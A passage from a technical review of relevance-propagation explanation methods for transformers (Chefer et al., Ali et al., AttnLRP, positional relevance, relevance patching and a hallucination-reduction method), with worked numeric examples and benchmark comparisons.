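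Chefer and colleagues' method worked well on images. In their pixel-flipping test on ImageNet photographs, which measured the area under a vision transformer's accuracy curve (lower is better), it scored 17.03. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices and ignores the rest of the network, scored 20.05, and the z⁺-rule scored 41.94. Explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one improved their method's score to 16.04 but left the z⁺-rule's almost unchanged at 41.93, which fits the earlier finding that the z⁺-rule's heatmaps hardly depend on the class.

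These results depend little on a Taylor argument. Chefer and colleagues describe their approach as "a mechanistic one" aimed at doing better on accepted benchmarks. In later work on transformers that combine two kinds of input, they found that leaving out the propagated relevances and keeping only the gradient-weighted attention improved the results in some layers. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) still describes the original method as assigning local relevance by the deep Taylor principle, which is accurate about the method's origin, although the method lacks the expansion at a root.

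### Treating attention weights as constants

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) first examine whether gradient × input conserves relevance, by calculating how much is lost or gained in each part of a transformer.

In attention, the discrepancy depends on the covariance between the logits and the values. In the example, raising the logit of 1.10 moves weight from the value of 8 to the value of 4, so the output falls. The derivative is −0.75, and multiplying it by the logit gives −0.82. This logit is the product of a query and a key, and gradient × input assigns −0.82 to each. The values receive 3 and 2, so the attributions sum to 3 + 2 − 0.82 − 0.82 = 3.36, although the output is 5.

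Layer normalization loses far more. With $\epsilon$ for the small constant that prevents division by zero, the inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through. This is because doubling all the inputs also doubles their standard deviation, so the output barely changes and its derivative in the direction of the input is close to zero.

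Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass. In attention, these are the weights $p_{ij}$ with which output $j$ collects information from token $i$. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and the usual rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

The values in the example receive 3 and 2, and the queries and keys receive nothing. The rule for layer normalization treats the standard deviation as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, which is also linear. A programmer can implement both rules by marking these quantities as constants and running ordinary gradient × input.

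The derivation uses conservation and local linearity instead of a root search, but the attention rule matches the root in the table where the value is zero and the weight is unchanged. The Taylor argument therefore supports the rule after the fact, but weights and values come from the same tokens, so there may be no possible input that sets the value to zero and leaves the weight unchanged. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that researchers had used the same rule for LSTM networks, where the signal takes all the relevance and the gate takes none.

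Ali and colleagues tested the rules by starting with an empty input and adding the most relevant parts first. On SST-2, a collection of movie reviews, the area under the curve for the correct class (higher is better) rose from 0.847 with plain gradient × input to 0.908 with both rules. The attention rule alone reached 0.855 and the normalization rule alone reached 0.907, so nearly all the improvement came from the normalization rule. The combination performed best on all nine datasets.

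They also used the rules to look for bias in a sentiment classifier. Names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed its output towards positive, while "chan" and "castro" pushed it towards negative. They found no consistent difference between male and female names.

### AttnLRP and its expansion points

Fixing the attention weights leaves one question unanswered, namely why a token attended to one token and not another. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore send relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. They present their rules as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation within the deep Taylor framework. Their starting point is a first-order expansion at a point $\tilde{x}$, with its terms regrouped:

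$$f(x) = \sum_i J_i\, x_i + \tilde{b}, \qquad \tilde{b} = f(\tilde{x}) - \sum_i J_i\, \tilde{x}_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $J_i$ is the derivative with respect to input $i$ at $\tilde{x}$. Each input receives relevance in proportion to $J_i x_i$, and the constant $\tilde{b}$ acts like a bias that can keep some of the relevance.

For softmax, Achtibat and colleagues expand at the actual input, $\tilde{x} = x$, whereas Montavon and colleagues had sought a root of the function. The earlier formula multiplies the derivative by $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$, so expanding at the input would assign the inputs zero relevance. The regrouped formula multiplies the derivative by $x_i$ instead, which moves part of the zero-order term to the inputs and leaves the rest in $\tilde{b}$.

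The regrouping is correct algebra, but the expansion does not require it. It supplies the slope, while measuring each logit from zero is a separate choice. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the result is the same as gradient × input. For the logits $x_i$ and attention weights $s_i$, the rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_k R(s_k)\Big)$$

Achtibat and colleagues justify the constant by noting that softmax gives each of $N$ inputs a weight of $1/N$ even when all the logits are zero. With logits of 5 and 0, the larger weight is 0.993 and its derivative with respect to the logit of 5 is 0.0066, so the decomposition assigns about 0.033 to the logits and 0.960 to the constant. The default weight accounts for only 0.5 of that 0.960. The other 0.46 goes to the constant because softmax is nearly flat at this point, even though the logit of 5 raised the weight from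 0.5 to 0.993. Achtibat and colleagues discuss this problem and recommend a higher softmax temperature, which makes the function less flat, when explaining a softmax at the network's output.

Forcing the logits to take all the relevance would strictly conserve it, but the result would be worse. A logit of exactly zero could then receive nonzero relevance, and the next rule down would divide by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues tried two such variants on the language model LLaMA 2-7B, with a question about an article on Mount Everest. The relevances reached magnitudes of $10^{15}$, compared with at most 4 for their own rule, and the heatmaps looked like noise.

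For products, they again expand at the actual input. Each of the two factors gets the full product, and the constant is minus the product. Dividing the constant equally leaves each factor with half. In matrix form, with attention weights $A$, values $V$ and output $O = AV$, the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ receives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\, O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp})$$

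where $\varepsilon$ is now a small stabilizing number. The values have a matching rule. This equal division also follows from genuine roots, if we average the shares (0, 3) and (3, 0) from the table. Achtibat and colleagues obtain it a second way, as the Shapley values with zero as the reference, which is a stronger justification than an expansion at the input.

Achtibat and colleagues expand normalization at zero, which is a root because the output there is zero. The expansion is extremely inaccurate. With $\epsilon$ = 0.000001, the slope at zero is 1,000, so an input of 1 has a first-order term of 1,000 even if the true output is about 1. The constant term makes up the difference, and they assign it to the same input. That input receives all the relevance whatever the slope is, so the expansion contributes little to the rule.

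| Operation | Expansion point | Is it a root? | What happens to the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Actual logits | No, none exists | It keeps its share |
| Product | Actual factors | Not if the product is nonzero | Both factors share it equally |
| Normalization | Zero | Yes | It returns to the same input |

### One attention step by hand

In the example that shows the effect of the AttnLRP rules, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the values are 4 and 8, and the output relevance is 5.

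1. The products are 3 and 2. Half of each goes to the values, which receive 1.5 and 1.
2. The attention weights receive the other halves, also 1.5 and 1, for a total of 2.5.
3. The logit of 1.10 receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) ≈ −0.41.
4. The logit of 0 receives nothing, because the rule multiplies by the logit.

The values and logits together receive about 2.09, and the softmax constant absorbs the other 2.91. The negative sign shows that a higher first logit would move attention away from the larger value and reduce the output. Ali and colleagues' rule assigns the values relevances of 3 and 2, which add up to 5 but do not reflect this effect.

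The softmax rule has a weakness. Adding the same number to both logits changes the relevance each one receives, even though the attention weights and the output stay exactly the same. With logits of 11.10 and 10, for example, the logits receive about −4.16 and 3.75 instead of −0.41 and 0, although the sum is unchanged.

### Which rule agrees better with removing tokens?

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by removing tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. The scores are the areas between the two resulting curves, so higher is better:

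| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, movie reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Constant attention weights, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Constant attention weights, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On images, almost all the gain comes from using the γ-rule in the linear layers, as AttnLRP also does for images. The softmax rule adds very little, and Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping it for vision transformers when speed matters. On text, AttnLRP has a clear advantage.

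The method also assigns relevance to hidden neurons, so its results can be checked more directly by changing those neurons. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", Achtibat and colleagues identified a neuron in the small language model Phi-1.5 that responds to text about cold. They switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, which they had found with AttnLRP for a different prompt. The model then continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This single example is not a systematic test, but it shows that the neurons affect the output.

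*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard, the change in the output when a single token is removed, and reaches a different conclusion. On two sets of movie reviews, with the language model BERT, treating attention weights as constants agreed better with these changes than AttnLRP did. The advantage came mainly from the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's product rule could be more useful in the earlier ones. The paper suggests that AttnLRP's softmax expansion may be responsible, because a local slope can miss the large effect of removing a token completely.

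The two results can both be true, because removing a single token measures its effect while all the others are present, whereas the cumulative test removes many tokens together. Neither test shows which set of rules follows more faithfully from a Taylor expansion.

You and colleagues also show that the product rule depends on how a programmer groups a calculation. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

| Calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
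|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Setting any factor to zero removes the full 24, so nothing in the function itself explains why the first two rows differ. You et al. confirmed the effect in small networks with linear attention, which has no softmax and so allows either grouping. In standard attention, the softmax separates the two matrix products and fixes their order, so this regrouping is impossible.

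### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observe that earlier methods discard the relevance of this information. Some models add a position vector $P_i$ to the token vector $E_i$ at the input. The sum then has relevance $R(z_i)$, and the position's share is

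$$R(P_i) = P_i\, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}$$

for each component of the vectors. If one component is 3 for the token and 1 for the position, a relevance of 4 divides into 3 and 1. Previous methods would have reported only the 3.

Many language models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as one factor of a product and give it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. They collect these shares separately in each layer and add the positive ones to the token's score. Because they drop the negative shares, the final scores may not add up to the prediction, even though each rule conserves relevance.

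The gains over AttnLRP are mostly modest. With LLaMA 3-8B on multiple-choice questions, the main score rose from 0.365 to 0.377, and the error in a related test fell from 66.4 to 61.3. With LLaMA 2-7B on movie reviews, the corresponding error fell from 7.63 to 6.52. For the smaller TinyLLaMA, it fell from 8.07 to 4.92, but using the position relevances alone lowered it further, to 3.92. On images, the new method separated objects from the background better than AttnLRP, but it did worse in half of the comparisons that removed the most relevant pixels first.

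Bakish and colleagues' paper discusses deep Taylor decomposition only as background. Its position rules reuse existing formulas for sums and products. The arguments for these rules concern conservation and faithfulness and involve no new Taylor expansion.

### Circuits, causes and hallucinations

Other recent work uses the propagated relevances to look for circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. Researchers often look for circuits with activation patching, in which they replace one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measure how the output changes. Doing this for every component is slow, so attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation. It multiplies each change in activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, with the second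 prompt supplying the comparison point.

*RelP* (2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the derivative in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The test covered eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, using 100 prompts in which a model has to identify which of two people receives something. Relevance patching tracked the true effects of activation patching more closely than attribution patching did, especially for the outputs of the feed-forward layers and for the residual stream, the running sum that the skip connections carry through the network. The modified coefficients are not derivatives of the model, so the Taylor argument for attribution patching does not apply to them. They are supported by the comparison with real interventions, which is better evidence for this purpose than the Taylor argument.

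In their causal study of time series, Wang and colleagues apply AttnLRP's rules by multiplying each input by a modified gradient, without using a root point. They use the average absolute relevance in place of the average squared derivative, so relevance propagation serves as an estimate of sensitivity, the quantity it was originally meant to improve on.

In practice, each new architecture usually needs its own code for propagating relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes an algorithm that instead uses the graph of elementary operations that software libraries already record for computing gradients. It processes an operation once all the relevance from later operations has arrived, and can postpone a step by storing the necessary calculations. This makes existing rules easier to apply but does not further justify them.

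In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) use relevance to change a model's behavior. Models that combine text with images or sound sometimes describe things that are not in the input. Allouche and Keshet computed AttnLRP relevances and found that text tokens received most of the relevance, while image or audio tokens received a small, spread-out share. This imbalance tended to be strongest when the model was wrong.

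Their method, LIME (unrelated to an older explanation method of the same name), works as follows each time the model produces a token:

1. Compute the relevance of every image, audio and text token for the current output.
2. Adjust the stored keys and values in a few small steps to raise the relative relevance of the image or audio tokens, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original predictions.
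3. Produce the next token and discard the adjustments.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture rose from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method. In longer image descriptions, the share of sentences that mention an object not in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there (72% instead of 75.2%). The adjustments require second derivatives because the relevances already contain first derivatives.

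LIME uses AttnLRP only as a score to increase, and makes no argument about expansion points. Its results show that raising this score makes the model use the image better, but the score could have this effect even if it did not divide the prediction correctly among the tokens.
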